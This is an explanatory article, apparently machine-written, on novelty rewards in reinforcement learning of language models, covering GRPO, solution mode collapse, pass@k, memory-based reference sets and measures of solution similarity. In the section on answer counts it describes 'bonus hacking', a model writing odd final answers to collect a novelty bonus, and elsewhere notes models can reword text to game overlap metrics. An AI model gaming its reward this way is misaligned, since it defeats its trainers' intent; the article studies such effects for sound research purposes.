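# Novelty rewards in reinforcement learning of language models: scoring each completion against earlier ones

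## Why reward a model for not repeating itself?

A novelty reward is a bonus added to a language model's score during training. The bonus is larger when the model's output is less like its earlier outputs, so a solution that uses familiar reasoning gets a smaller bonus than one that takes a different approach. Researchers use novelty rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and from small and mid-sized models with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

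Ordinary training makes models better at reaching a correct answer, but they also tend to settle on one way of reaching it. The novelty reward is meant to counter this tendency.

### How the ordinary training works

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually differ. One full output, including the reasoning and final answer, is a completion, also called a response or rollout.

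Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses that variation. The trainer samples several completions for a problem with a checkable answer. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns the verifiable reward, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful completions more probable and failed ones less probable. The program checks only the final answer, so the reasoning that led to it receives no separate reward.

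The algorithm in most of the work on novelty rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO. It scores each completion against its siblings, the other completions sampled for the same prompt at the same step. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set it out, each completion gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

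In a group of six completions, four of them correct, the mean reward is 4/6, about 0.67, and the standard deviation is about 0.47. Each correct completion gets an advantage of (1 − 0.67) / 0.47, about +0.71, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.67) / 0.47, about −1.41. A positive advantage makes the completion more likely after the update, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude makes the change stronger. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a completion, whether the step it belongs to is good or bad. If all six completions are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

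### Why the output narrows

Suppose three of the four correct completions in that group use algebra and the fourth uses geometry. All four get +0.71, so the geometric solution gets no extra credit for being the only one of its kind. A model that always used algebra could get the same reward as one that could use both methods.

That alone does not make geometry disappear. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models training as a smooth flow without sampling noise, and in that idealisation GRPO leaves the ratio between any two correct solutions unchanged. Algebra is three times as common as geometry, so it gets three times the reinforcement and stays three times as common. But real training draws only a handful of completions per problem, so chance affects which solutions are reinforced. A method that accounts for 5% of completions is missing from about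 74% of groups of six. Nothing in the reward restores the ratio after a run of bad luck, so it drifts, and nearly all of the probability can end up on a few solutions.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger version of the mechanism, in which a method with a small early lead appears in more samples, gets more reinforcement, and so appears even more often. The paper also shows, under idealised assumptions, that this process is hard to reverse because as a method becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a sample and its expected effect on the update approach zero. The two models differ on whether training actively favours the leading method or only fails to protect the others. This difference hardly matters for a novelty reward, since in both models the ordinary reward does nothing to favour the rarer method.

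It is hard to measure how much narrowing happens in practice, because someone has to decide when two correct solutions count as different. D'Aliberti and colleagues use problems for which a program can check a completion and also tell which solution it contains. Their benchmark covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, short Python programs, algebra and constrained planning. They compute the probability that two correct completions for the same problem contain different solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, this probability fell during training in 14 of 15 comparisons across five domains and three training algorithms. The steepest fall was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after training with a GRPO variant.

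Some of this is only indirect evidence about reasoning, because different solutions to a graph colouring problem are different answers. The arithmetic and algebra problems are closer to what novelty rewards are for, since their different solutions are different routes to the same answer.

Large current models also produce very little variety on these problems, even when their answers are correct. D'Aliberti and colleagues drew eight completions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 were correct, but each set of eight contained an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings. There is no measurement of the model before its reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this result what caused the lack of variety.

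### One attempt or many

Researchers usually measure lost variety with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled completions is correct. Pass@1 is accuracy with a single attempt. If the model solves a given problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem half the time and another 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is about 91%, because sixteen attempts nearly always solve the easier problem and usually solve the harder one. If training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 80% but lowers it to zero on the harder one, perhaps because the model has stopped using the only method that worked there, pass@1 rises to 40% while pass@16 falls to 50%.

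In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a standard set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Training samples eight completions per problem, and if one is correct, the estimated p is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at practically 100%. Further updates on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but they can still concentrate probability on the completions that are already most likely.

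Narrowing is common with an ordinary answer check, but the resulting loss in pass@k is often small, and some set-ups avoid it. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tested each on six tasks. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the model scored lower than before training on both pass@16 and pass@32. Averaged over tasks, the loss in pass@32 was 0.3 to 1.6 points. In a harder setting, which used competition mathematics and a model already trained for long reasoning, GRPO raised average pass@16 on the mathematics benchmarks from 73.5% to 74.7% and pass@32 from 77.4% to 78.0%.

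Pass@k has two limitations. First, it can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues found that their model later solved some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts at the start, but a larger number changed from solved to unsolved, so the total fell. Second, pass@k counts correct answers regardless of method, so a model with a single method that always works scores 100%.

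### A documented collapse

The most dramatic figures come from training without an answer key. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) samples a group of completions, treats the most common final answer as correct, and rewards the completions that agree with it. Because the reward depends only on agreement with the majority, nothing counteracts the narrowing.

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) used TTRL to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it on the 30 problems of AIME24, the 2024 edition of a hard American school competition, then tested it on those problems and on four other benchmarks.

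| Benchmark | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@16 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (training problems) | 10.0 → 16.7 | 32.4 → 16.7 |
| AIME25 (next year's problems) | 5.5 → 4.6 | 30.0 → 18.5 |
| MATH | 67.4 → 73.8 | 89.6 → 84.5 |
| AMC | 39.3 → 43.6 | 75.2 → 65.8 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 34.4 → 35.1 | 85.6 → 73.5 |

The strangest row is AIME24, where pass@1 and pass@16 were both 16.7% after training. The two can only be equal if the model solves each problem either every time or never. The model therefore got the same five of the 30 problems right on essentially every attempt, and fifteen more attempts at the other 25 gained nothing. On AIME25, which the model had not trained on, pass@16 fell from 30.0% to 18.5% and pass@1 also slipped, so the loss of variety did not improve accuracy there.

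This is close to a worst case. Thirty problems make a tiny training set, and a majority vote can reinforce a wrong answer. With a much larger training set, the same method left AIME25 pass@16 at 28.6, barely below the starting point. Zhou and colleagues also ran these experiments as the baseline for their own method, EVOL-RL, which adds a novelty reward to the majority vote, and baselines seldom get the most careful tuning. The direction of the effect agrees with results from training that checks answers for correctness, but its size is probably not typical.

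### Why more randomness is a different remedy

There are two older ways to get more varied output. One is to raise the sampling temperature, which evens out the token probabilities so that unlikely tokens are picked more often. The other is to add an entropy bonus during training. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The trainer averages entropy over the positions in a completion and adds it, with some weight, to the objective being maximised.

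D'Aliberti and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature can produce more distinct solutions, though it sometimes lowers accuracy. But as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out, no sampling method can recover a strategy whose probability training has reduced to zero.

An entropy bonus rewards unpredictable tokens, which may not produce different reasoning. A model that chooses evenly between "so", "hence" and "therefore" at every step has higher entropy than one that always writes "so", but it may be doing the same algebra every time. A model can also raise its entropy by being erratic in ways that lead to wrong answers. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes this second point about whole completions as well as single tokens: wrong completions vastly outnumber correct ones, so training a model to spread probability over all possible completions tends to spread it over wrong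 ones.

Measurements fit the argument. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared models trained under six objectives at two sizes. Token entropy was higher in failed completions than in successful ones, while the estimated range of correct methods had shrunk in every trained model for which the paper could report it. Those estimates relied on a model's judgments and covered restricted sets of prompts. *DyJR* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, tested an entropy bonus directly and found that GRPO averaged 29.8% accuracy over six benchmarks without the bonus and 29.7% with it. The test used one training set-up and measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the bonus made the completions more varied.

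A novelty reward compares each completion with earlier ones. Temperature and an entropy bonus act on the probabilities for the next token and keep no record of what the model has written, so they would treat the thousandth copy of a solution just like the first. A novelty reward can be used with both, and Zhou and colleagues combine theirs with an entropy bonus.

### The basic form

In its simplest form the idea is one line:

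total reward = task reward + weight × novelty

In the earlier group of six, three completions are correct by algebra, one is correct by geometry, and two are wrong. Suppose novelty ranges from 0 to 1, with the near-identical algebra solutions scoring 0.1 each and the geometric one 0.9. If each correct completion receives 1 plus 0.5 times its novelty, and each wrong one receives 0, the rewards are 1.05 for each algebra solution, 1.45 for the geometric one and 0 for the two failures. The GRPO formula then gives advantages of about +0.51 for each algebra solution, +1.22 for the geometric one and −1.37 for each wrong one. All the correct solutions still have positive advantages, but the geometric solution's is now more than twice as large as each algebra solution's.

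The hope is that a small novelty term breaks ties among correct solutions without reducing correctness. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified objective, expected correctness plus a weight times the average dissimilarity of two sampled completions. If the weight is positive but below 1/(2D), where D is the largest possible dissimilarity, the best achievable model still puts all its probability on correct completions and gives some to every correct method. Without the extra term, a model that uses only one correct method can score as well as one that uses several.

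The proof assumes that completions using different methods are always less alike, on the chosen measure, than completions using the same method. It also concerns the best achievable model, which training may never reach. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes between a model that fails to carry a method through and one that never starts on it. In the second case, a novelty reward has nothing to reward, because it applies only to completions that the model samples.

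Published designs also differ from the one-line formula. *ExTra* (2026), for instance, adds novelty to the advantage after GRPO has computed it, and only for correct completions. The designer of such a reward must choose which completions to compare a new one with, how to measure their similarity, and how to combine the result with the reward for a correct answer.

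## Which earlier completions is a new one compared with?

Rewarding novelty against a record of the past comes from evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that keep a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly vary the better ones. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used such a method to evolve controllers for simulated robots in mazes. Their novelty search selected the robots whose behaviour was least like that of earlier robots, rather than those that came closest to the exit.

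In the maze experiments, a robot's behaviour was the point where it ended up. Its novelty was the average distance from that point to the nearest few end points in the current population and an archive of past behaviours. Without the archive, a population could drift from the left half of the maze to the right, then score as novel again by drifting back.

A novelty reward for a language model needs something like that archive, a reference set against which the trainer scores each new completion. Researchers have tried at least six such sets.

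| Reference set | What the trainer stores | For how long | What a repeat costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings only | Nothing | One training step | More for each similar sibling |
| Memory per prompt | Vectors for the last few correct completions | Until newer ones displace them | Most of the bonus, while a similar completion is in memory |
| Full history | Every output so far | The whole run | More for each similar output on record |
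| Answer counts | One counter per distinct final answer | The whole run | The bonus shrinks as the count rises |
| Past errors | A vector for each wrong completion | The whole run | A penalty that grows up to a cap |
| Frozen model | A copy of the starting model | The whole run | Nothing |

### Siblings only

Comparing a completion with the others in its GRPO group takes the least extra computation, because GRPO samples the group anyway. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tested a simple version that subtracts 1/n from a completion's reward for every other completion in the group with the same final answer, where n is the group size. If five completions in a group of eight agree, each of the five loses 4/8, or 0.5, while a completion with a unique answer loses nothing.

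Siblings all come from the same version of the model, so comparing a completion with them measures how common its method is now. The bonus for a rare method therefore shrinks as training makes that method more common. In the earlier group of six, the geometry completion gets a large bonus because it is the only one that uses geometry. If training raised geometry to half of all completions, the two methods would be equally common and would get the same bonus on average.

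The weakness is that nothing carries over to the next step. Song and colleagues point out that a model could give the same eight distinct answers every time it sees an unsolved problem and never be penalized, even though it is trying nothing new. A small group also gives a noisy estimate of what is common.

In their measurements, the sibling penalty raised the number of distinct answers per group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on problems the model had not yet solved, but the number stayed at 2.3 on solved problems. They also tried a bonus of 1 for each answer that no sibling shared, and saw no meaningful improvement in training or test results.

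### A memory for each prompt

*ExTra* compares each new correct completion with its correct siblings and also with the six most recent correct completions for the same prompt. It compares their embeddings, which are vectors, produced by a separate model, that place texts of similar meaning close together. The bonus depends only on the closest match. A correct completion with nothing to compare against, such as the first one sampled for a hard problem, gets the full bonus.

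How much this memory matters depends on how often a prompt comes back. *ExTra* trains for 250 steps of 512 prompts, or 128,000 visits. Its training set, MATH-DAPO, is cited to the same source as DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of roughly 17,000 problems that also appears in *The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If the two sets are the same, each prompt would come up about 7.5 times, or once every 33 steps, and receive about 45 completions in total, of which the memory holds at most six. The true number of visits is slightly lower because *ExTra* gives some places in each batch to partial solutions for the model to continue.

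Groups also have six completions, so one visit in which all six are correct replaces everything stored. On a problem that the model solves one time in six, six entries would span about six visits, which is most of the run. The memory therefore covers the fewest visits on problems that the model already solves reliably, where a single method has also had the most chance to become dominant.

A short memory lets an abandoned method count as new again. Suppose one completion uses geometry at the third visit, and all six solve the problem correctly with algebra at the fourth. A geometric solution at the fifth visit then gets the same bonus as if the model had never produced one. This is a defect if the bonus is meant to help discover new methods, because it rewards the same discovery twice. It is useful if the aim is a final model that still uses several methods, because it rewards a method that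 is about to disappear.

The paper proves that the bonus equals the number of newly covered methods under two conditions. Two solutions must have similarity 1 if they share a method and 0 if they don't, and the memory must hold one representative of every method found so far. A memory of the six most recent completions doesn't meet the second condition, because six algebraic solutions in a row will push out an earlier geometric one. To meet it, the trainer would have to know which completions share a method.

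The experiments don't establish how much the memory contributes. The paper varies the weight of the bonus and the similarity measure, but doesn't compare the six-entry memory with a longer one or with siblings alone.

### The whole training history

The closest match to the 2011 archive comes from red teaming, in which one model learns to write test prompts that expose faults in another. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) kept every prompt that the first model had written since training began. They rewarded each new prompt for sharing few short word sequences with the stored prompts, as measured by a low Self-BLEU score, and for having an embedding unlike theirs.

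The embedding term, as printed, is minus the sum of a new text's similarities to everything in the record, so its magnitude grows with the record. If a new text has an average similarity of 0.3 to the record, the term is −30 when the record holds 100 texts and −3,000 when it holds 10,000. The gap between two candidates grows in the same way. A text with an average similarity of 0.2 beats the first one by 10 points when the record holds 100 texts and by 1,000 when it holds 10,000. Under a fixed weight, a term like this would eventually outweigh the task reward.

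Dividing by the size of the archive keeps the scale constant but creates another problem, because the average barely rises when a new completion copies an old one. If a completion exactly copies one of 10,000 archived texts and has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others, its average similarity is 0.20008. Novelty search and *ExTra* avoid both problems by comparing only with the nearest entries.

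Hong and colleagues found that their model's outputs were more varied than those of two other reinforcement-learning methods, both by Self-BLEU and by embedding distance. The reward is based on the same two measures, so the result confirms that the optimisation worked but is weaker evidence that a reader would find the outputs more varied. They trained GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

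*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a reimplementation of this curiosity reward, which penalises similarity to earlier batches, as a baseline. On the paper's embedding-based diversity score, where higher means more varied, the model scored 0.24 before reinforcement learning, 0.02 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 0.08 with the curiosity reward. The penalty therefore recovered only part of the lost variety. Beutel and colleagues add that the outputs looked "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite their seemingly high diversity on the metrics.

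Their own method uses a much smaller record that the model can read. The model writes several outputs in a row with its earlier attempts in view, and each output after the first gets a higher reward the less it resembles the closest earlier attempt. This raised the diversity score to 0.15, compared with 0.11 for a version with the same other changes but no sequence of attempts. The difference is modest, and the scores varied between training runs by 0.03 and 0.01 respectively. Still, the model can learn a general rule of departing from whatever is above it in the context, which it couldn't do with a hidden record.

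### Counting final answers

Mathematics problems allow a much more compact record. Song and colleagues found that even with a large number of samples, their models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average. A program can keep a counter for each, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. Their bonus for an answer is

bonus = min(1, 1/√N)

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. The bonus is 1 at N = 1, 0.5 at N = 4 and 0.1 at N = 100. A hundred repetitions of one answer earn about 18.6 in total, while a hundred different answers earn 100.

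The formula comes from the upper confidence bound, a standard method for choosing among options with uncertain rewards. After N trials of an option, the error in its estimated reward is roughly proportional to 1/√N, so a bonus of that size favours options that are still poorly known.

The obvious way for a model to exploit such a bonus is to reason as usual and write a strange number at the end. Song and colleagues call this "bonus hacking". To prevent it, they mask the final answer during the update, so the training signal changes the probabilities of the reasoning tokens but not those of the answer tokens. The bonus can then make an unusual answer more likely only by making the reasoning that leads to it more likely. The model could still learn reasoning that drifts towards odd answers.

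When trained with the plain bonus, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base solved more of the training problems and tried more distinct answers on the unsolved ones. Test results improved clearly only for the Llama model trained on the easier problems.

They attribute this to a flaw in the analogy with uncertain rewards. An answer checker always gives the same verdict on a given answer, so one failed attempt shows that the answer is wrong. Yet the bonus is still 0.71 the second time the model gives the same wrong answer and 0.5 the fourth time. They suspect that these pointless repeats hurt performance on new problems.

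Subtracting a baseline helped, and the best variant used a constant one. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive signal the first three times it appears, nothing the fourth time and a negative signal after that. The trainer switches the term off when every completion in a group is correct, because otherwise it would make a correct answer less likely just for being familiar. The constant-baseline variant improved test results consistently across models and datasets, and in most settings it had the best pass@k at every k tested, up to 32.

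Variety improved less than the gain in accuracy might suggest. In some settings, pass@8, pass@16 and pass@32 at the end of training were about the same as with ordinary GRPO. Groups of eight contained 2.88 distinct answers on average after ordinary training, 2.93 with the count-based bonus and 3.23 with the sibling penalty. Song and colleagues explain the difference with an extreme case in which a model fills a whole group with copies of the answer that has the lowest count, and every copy earns a high bonus. Comparison with past completions rewards a model for covering many answers over the course of training, while comparison with siblings rewards variety at a single moment, which is what benefits a user who draws several completions from the finished model. The two can be combined, as in *ExTra*, which uses both a memory and siblings.

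For reasoning, answer counts have a more basic limitation. An algebraic and a geometric solution that reach the same correct answer share one counter, so the bonus can't favour either, and it can directly diversify only the wrong attempts. That can still be useful, because a loss of diversity on one problem spreads to others. On training questions it had not yet solved, which therefore gave it no learning signal, the trained model produced fewer distinct answers than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. Song and colleagues attribute this to what the trained model had learned on the solved questions.

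They also give a theoretical condition under which counting answers is enough. They treat the possible lines of reasoning as K options that lead to only m different answers, and measure the reward lost over T attempts compared with always choosing the best option. If learning about one line of reasoning reveals nothing about the others, this loss grows in proportion to K in the worst case, however the algorithm counts. If one observation identifies every line of reasoning with the same answer, the loss is at most of order √(mT log T), which doesn't depend on K. Real models fall between these two cases, so the value of counting answers depends on how far an update to one solution carries over to others with the same answer.

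### Remembering only the mistakes

MEDS, a method by Liu and colleagues, stores past wrong completions for each prompt and subtracts more reward when a new wrong completion resembles many of them. It rewards novelty only among wrong completions, so a correct completion that uses a different method gets no extra reward.

To represent a completion, the trainer takes the first token of its final answer and reads off the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, at each of the last 14 layers of the network. The resulting 14 numbers are meant to act as a fingerprint of the computation that led to the answer. The training run has to compute most of this anyway, so it needs no separate embedding model. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then groups the fingerprints that lie close together, without needing to know the number of groups in advance. A wrong completion in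 a cluster of size |C| loses

penalty = min(α log(|C| + 1), β)

with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 for two of the three models, and a fifth of those values for the largest. If the logarithm is natural, a cluster of two costs 0.11, a cluster of six costs 0.19, and every cluster of seven or more costs the maximum of 0.2. MEDS samples 16 completions per visit, so a common mistake can reach the cap in a single visit. The long memory mainly affects errors that turn up once or twice at a time.

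Fingerprints can separate mistakes that answer counts would merge. In the paper's worked example, two completions give the same wrong answer, 1342, but fall into different clusters. The example isn't very convincing, though, because both completions start from the same misreading of the problem. They look for a number with exactly three divisors, when the question asks for three divisors with a given sum.

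The main comparison is with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that MEDS builds on. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1, DAPO → MEDS | Pass@128, DAPO → MEDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.60 → 52.49 | 80.29 → 81.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.61 → 56.47 | 82.85 → 84.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.11 → 66.72 | 80.24 → 84.61 |

The gain in the top row looks large partly because DAPO lowered Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 score from the 48.36% it had before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score the variety of the completions during training, and MEDS scored higher than DAPO both within a step and between earlier and later steps.

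An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B puts all errors into one cluster, so the penalty no longer depends on which mistake the model made. Average pass@1 drops to 55.14% and pass@128 to 82.60%, both slightly below DAPO. Penalising errors more heavily therefore doesn't explain the gain by itself, and the grouping seems to matter. But the differences are around a point, and the evidence for the grouping is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. They write that every variant with clustering beats DAPO. By their own averages, only the version with the last 14 layers does so on both pass@1 and pass@128, and each of the other three falls below DAPO on one of the two.

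The clusters also only loosely match a grouping by type of error. Liu and colleagues had Claude assign 800 wrong completions to 11 types of error, then checked how often the clustering agreed with Claude on whether two completions belonged together. The 14-layer fingerprints agreed with Claude on 61.2% of pairs. The single-cluster version, which puts every pair together, agreed on 45.2%. Putting each completion in its own cluster would therefore have scored about 55%, only six points below the 14-layer fingerprints.

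### A reward that changes during training

An ordinary answer check gives a correct completion the same reward at every step, but a reward that depends on a record of earlier completions shrinks each time the same completion appears. In the group of six, the geometric solution had a novelty of 0.9. If that solution is still in memory the next time the prompt is sampled, a near-copy might score 0.1. The first update would then have made geometric solutions more likely because of a bonus that they would now mostly lose.

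The bonus still has some use because the extra probability from the first update remains, and at the next visit the geometric solution can still earn the full reward for being correct. But the prompt looks the same at every visit, so the model usually has no access to the record and can't learn to do whatever it hasn't done yet. Each update only shifts its probabilities a little towards whatever was new, in a direction that changes from visit to visit.

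GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each completion's reward. If the reward already includes the bonus, any decline in the bonus shared by all completions in the group cancels out, and only the differences between them affect the update. If the trainer adds the bonus after the subtraction, as *ExTra* does, the full decline affects the update.

A reward that changes as the record changes also makes training curves hard to interpret. Average novelty may fall because the model's completions are becoming less varied, or just because the record is filling up. *ExTra* reports that its novelty signal stayed active throughout training, but that is easier with six stored completions than with thousands. A fair comparison between two stages of training needs a fixed measure, such as the variety within a fresh set of completions from each stage.

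The plain count-based bonus approaches zero for any answer the model keeps giving. Late in training, the reward therefore depends almost entirely on correctness, and the usual narrowing of the model's answers could resume. A bonus based only on recent completions doesn't fade in this way, because older completions drop out of the comparison.

### A fixed standard instead of a record

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, use a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning instead of a growing record of completions. They reward correct completions to which this copy assigns low probability. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and used mathematics only for testing.

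For each token in a completion, the frozen copy gives a surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to that token given everything before it. The novelty score is the average of the 100 largest surprisals. An average over all tokens would hardly differ between completions in the same group, because completions run to around 25,000 tokens and most are predictable. Averaging only the top 100 made these differences 10 to 15 times larger.

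The trainer then compares each score with those of the other correct completions for the same prompt. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the reward. Suppose the reward for a correct answer is 1, three algebraic solutions have scores of 3, and a geometric one has a score of 5. The algebraic solutions then receive total rewards of 0.94 each, and the geometric one receives 1.17.

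The argument for freezing the copy is that a given text then gets the same score throughout training. If the trainer measured surprise with the current model instead, the standard would drift towards whatever the model had most recently learned to do.

The bonus's observed effect on behaviour fits its purpose. On hard mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning cut the number of tentative hypotheses per completion from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number of times the model backed out of an approach from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, backing out returned to its earlier level and hypotheses recovered to about 60% of their earlier level. The frozen copy also does both of these things, but rewarding text that the copy predicts poorly can still preserve them, probably because the score depends on individual tokens. A model may change course fairly often even though any particular place where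 it does so is hard to predict.

The drawback of this stability is that repeating a method doesn't lower its score. If training settles on one method to which the frozen copy assigns low probability, the thousandth solution of that kind scores as high as the first. The comparison with siblings doesn't fix this. If four correct completions all use that method and score 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03, dividing by the standard deviation stretches the differences until the rewards run from 0.87 to 1.13, a wider gap than the one between algebra and geometry above. When the whole group reasons in the same way, the formula still gives full-size bonuses, but they reward only more surprising wording.

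## How is the similarity of two completions measured?

A novelty reward requires a numerical measure of how similar two completions are, but no formula directly computes whether two solutions use the same method. Researchers instead measure shared phrases, similar meaning or shared equations, which are easier to compute, or they ask another model to judge the similarity. These measures can give different results for the same pair of solutions, so the choice of measure determines what the model gets a bonus for.

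A small problem shows how they differ. Five people arrive at a party one at a time, and everyone shakes hands once with everyone else. How many handshakes are there? Here are three correct solutions:

- **A:** "Each person shakes 4 hands. That makes 20 but counts each handshake twice, so the answer is 10."
- **B:** "Five people have four partners apiece. We halve 20 to avoid counting pairs double, so the answer is 10."
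- **C:** "Each person shakes hands on arrival. That makes 0+1+2+3+4 and counts each handshake once, so the answer is 10."

A and B both multiply 5 by 4 and halve the result, while C adds up the handshakes as each person arrives. But most of C's phrasing matches A's, and B shares little with A beyond the last few words. A good measure would put A and B close together and C far from both.

### Shared word sequences

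The cheapest measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. A sequence of two words is a bigram. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, define the bigram distance between two solutions as

distance = 1 − (number of bigrams in both) / (number of bigrams in either)

If we ignore capitals and punctuation and treat the sum in C as one word, A has 17 bigrams, and B and C have 18 each. A and B share four: "so the", "the answer", "answer is" and "is 10". A and C share those four and five more: "each person", "person shakes", "that makes", "counts each" and "each handshake".

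| Pair | Same method? | Bigrams in both | Bigrams in either | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 4 | 31 | 0.87 |
| A and C | No | 9 | 26 | 0.65 |
| B and C | No | 4 | 32 | 0.88 |

The ranking is wrong because A and B, which use the same method, are further apart than A and C, which use different methods. If A were the only completion in the reference set, B would get a bonus of 0.87 for repeating A's method in different words, while C would get only 0.65 for using a new method.

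This example is contrived, but Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real model outputs. In their example, two solutions use the discriminant of a quadratic equation and differ only in the details of the algebra. A third uses a different method but shares much of its notation with one of them. The usual measures score that pair as more similar than the two discriminant solutions.

BLEU, a score originally used to compare machine translations with human ones, extends the count to longer sequences. It separately calculates the shares of a text's single words, bigrams, trigrams and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference text, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score if the text is shorter than its reference. With A as the reference, B scores 0.20 and C scores 0.34, so B is also the more novel solution by BLEU.

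Self-BLEU applies BLEU to a set of texts by scoring each one against all the others and averaging the results. A high Self-BLEU means that the texts repeat each other's phrases. DIVER, one of the training methods that Lee and colleagues examine, compares a completion with each sibling separately and averages 1 − BLEU. Hong and colleagues use all earlier outputs as references at once, so a phrase counts as a repeat if it occurs in any of them. With thousands of references, even a new argument is likely to consist largely of such phrases.

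Counting shared word sequences is a good way to detect copying, and it doesn't require running another model. But a model can lower the overlap by choosing different words, and the count doesn't distinguish that from choosing a different method.

### Cosine similarity of embeddings

An embedding typically consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v:

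cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1. *ExTra* reports no negative values between completions in its runs, so its bonus of 1 minus the similarity stays between 0 and 1.

Embeddings can capture some similarities between differently worded phrases. "Shakes 4 hands" and "four partners apiece" share no words, but an embedding model can place them close together because they mean similar things here. A and B should therefore be more similar when measured by embeddings than by bigrams.

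It doesn't guarantee that A and B end up closer than A and C. Embedding models usually learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training raises the similarity of these pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones, so the model learns to recognise texts about the same thing. All three solutions are about handshakes at the same party. Whether a solution halves a product or adds up a series is a small part of its meaning, and general training on text pairs does little to emphasise it.

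Embeddings also take more computing time than n-grams. In *ExTra*'s timings, the embedding-based reward added about 201 seconds to each training step, and an n-gram reward added about 37.

### Distinct equations

In mathematics, a program can ignore the prose and compare equations. The Distinct-Equations score of a set of solutions is

number of different equations / total number of equations

Suppose A and B both write 5 × 4 = 20 and 20 ÷ 2 = 10, while C writes 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The three completions contain five equations, three of them distinct, so the set scores 3/5 = 0.6. To score each completion individually, DIVER takes the share of its equations that appear in none of the other completions. A and B then score 0, and C, which uses a different method, scores 1.

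The result depends on how the equations in each solution are written. If B contains the single line (5 × 4) ÷ 2 = 10, the set has four equations, all different. The set and each solution then score 1, unless the program treats B's line as equivalent to A's two. Lee and colleagues give y = mx + b and mx − y + b = 0 as an example of one equation written two ways. An irrelevant equation also raises the score of the completion that includes it. A solution written entirely in words, as A, B and C are above, has no equations, so DIVER's formula gives it 0 however original it is.

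### Comparing solutions step by step

Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), described by Lee and colleagues, compares the steps of two solutions. A language model first summarises each solution as a list of steps, and an embedding model converts each step into a vector. For every step in one solution, a program finds the closest step in the other and records the cosine distance between them (1 minus their cosine similarity). RPD is the average of these distances.

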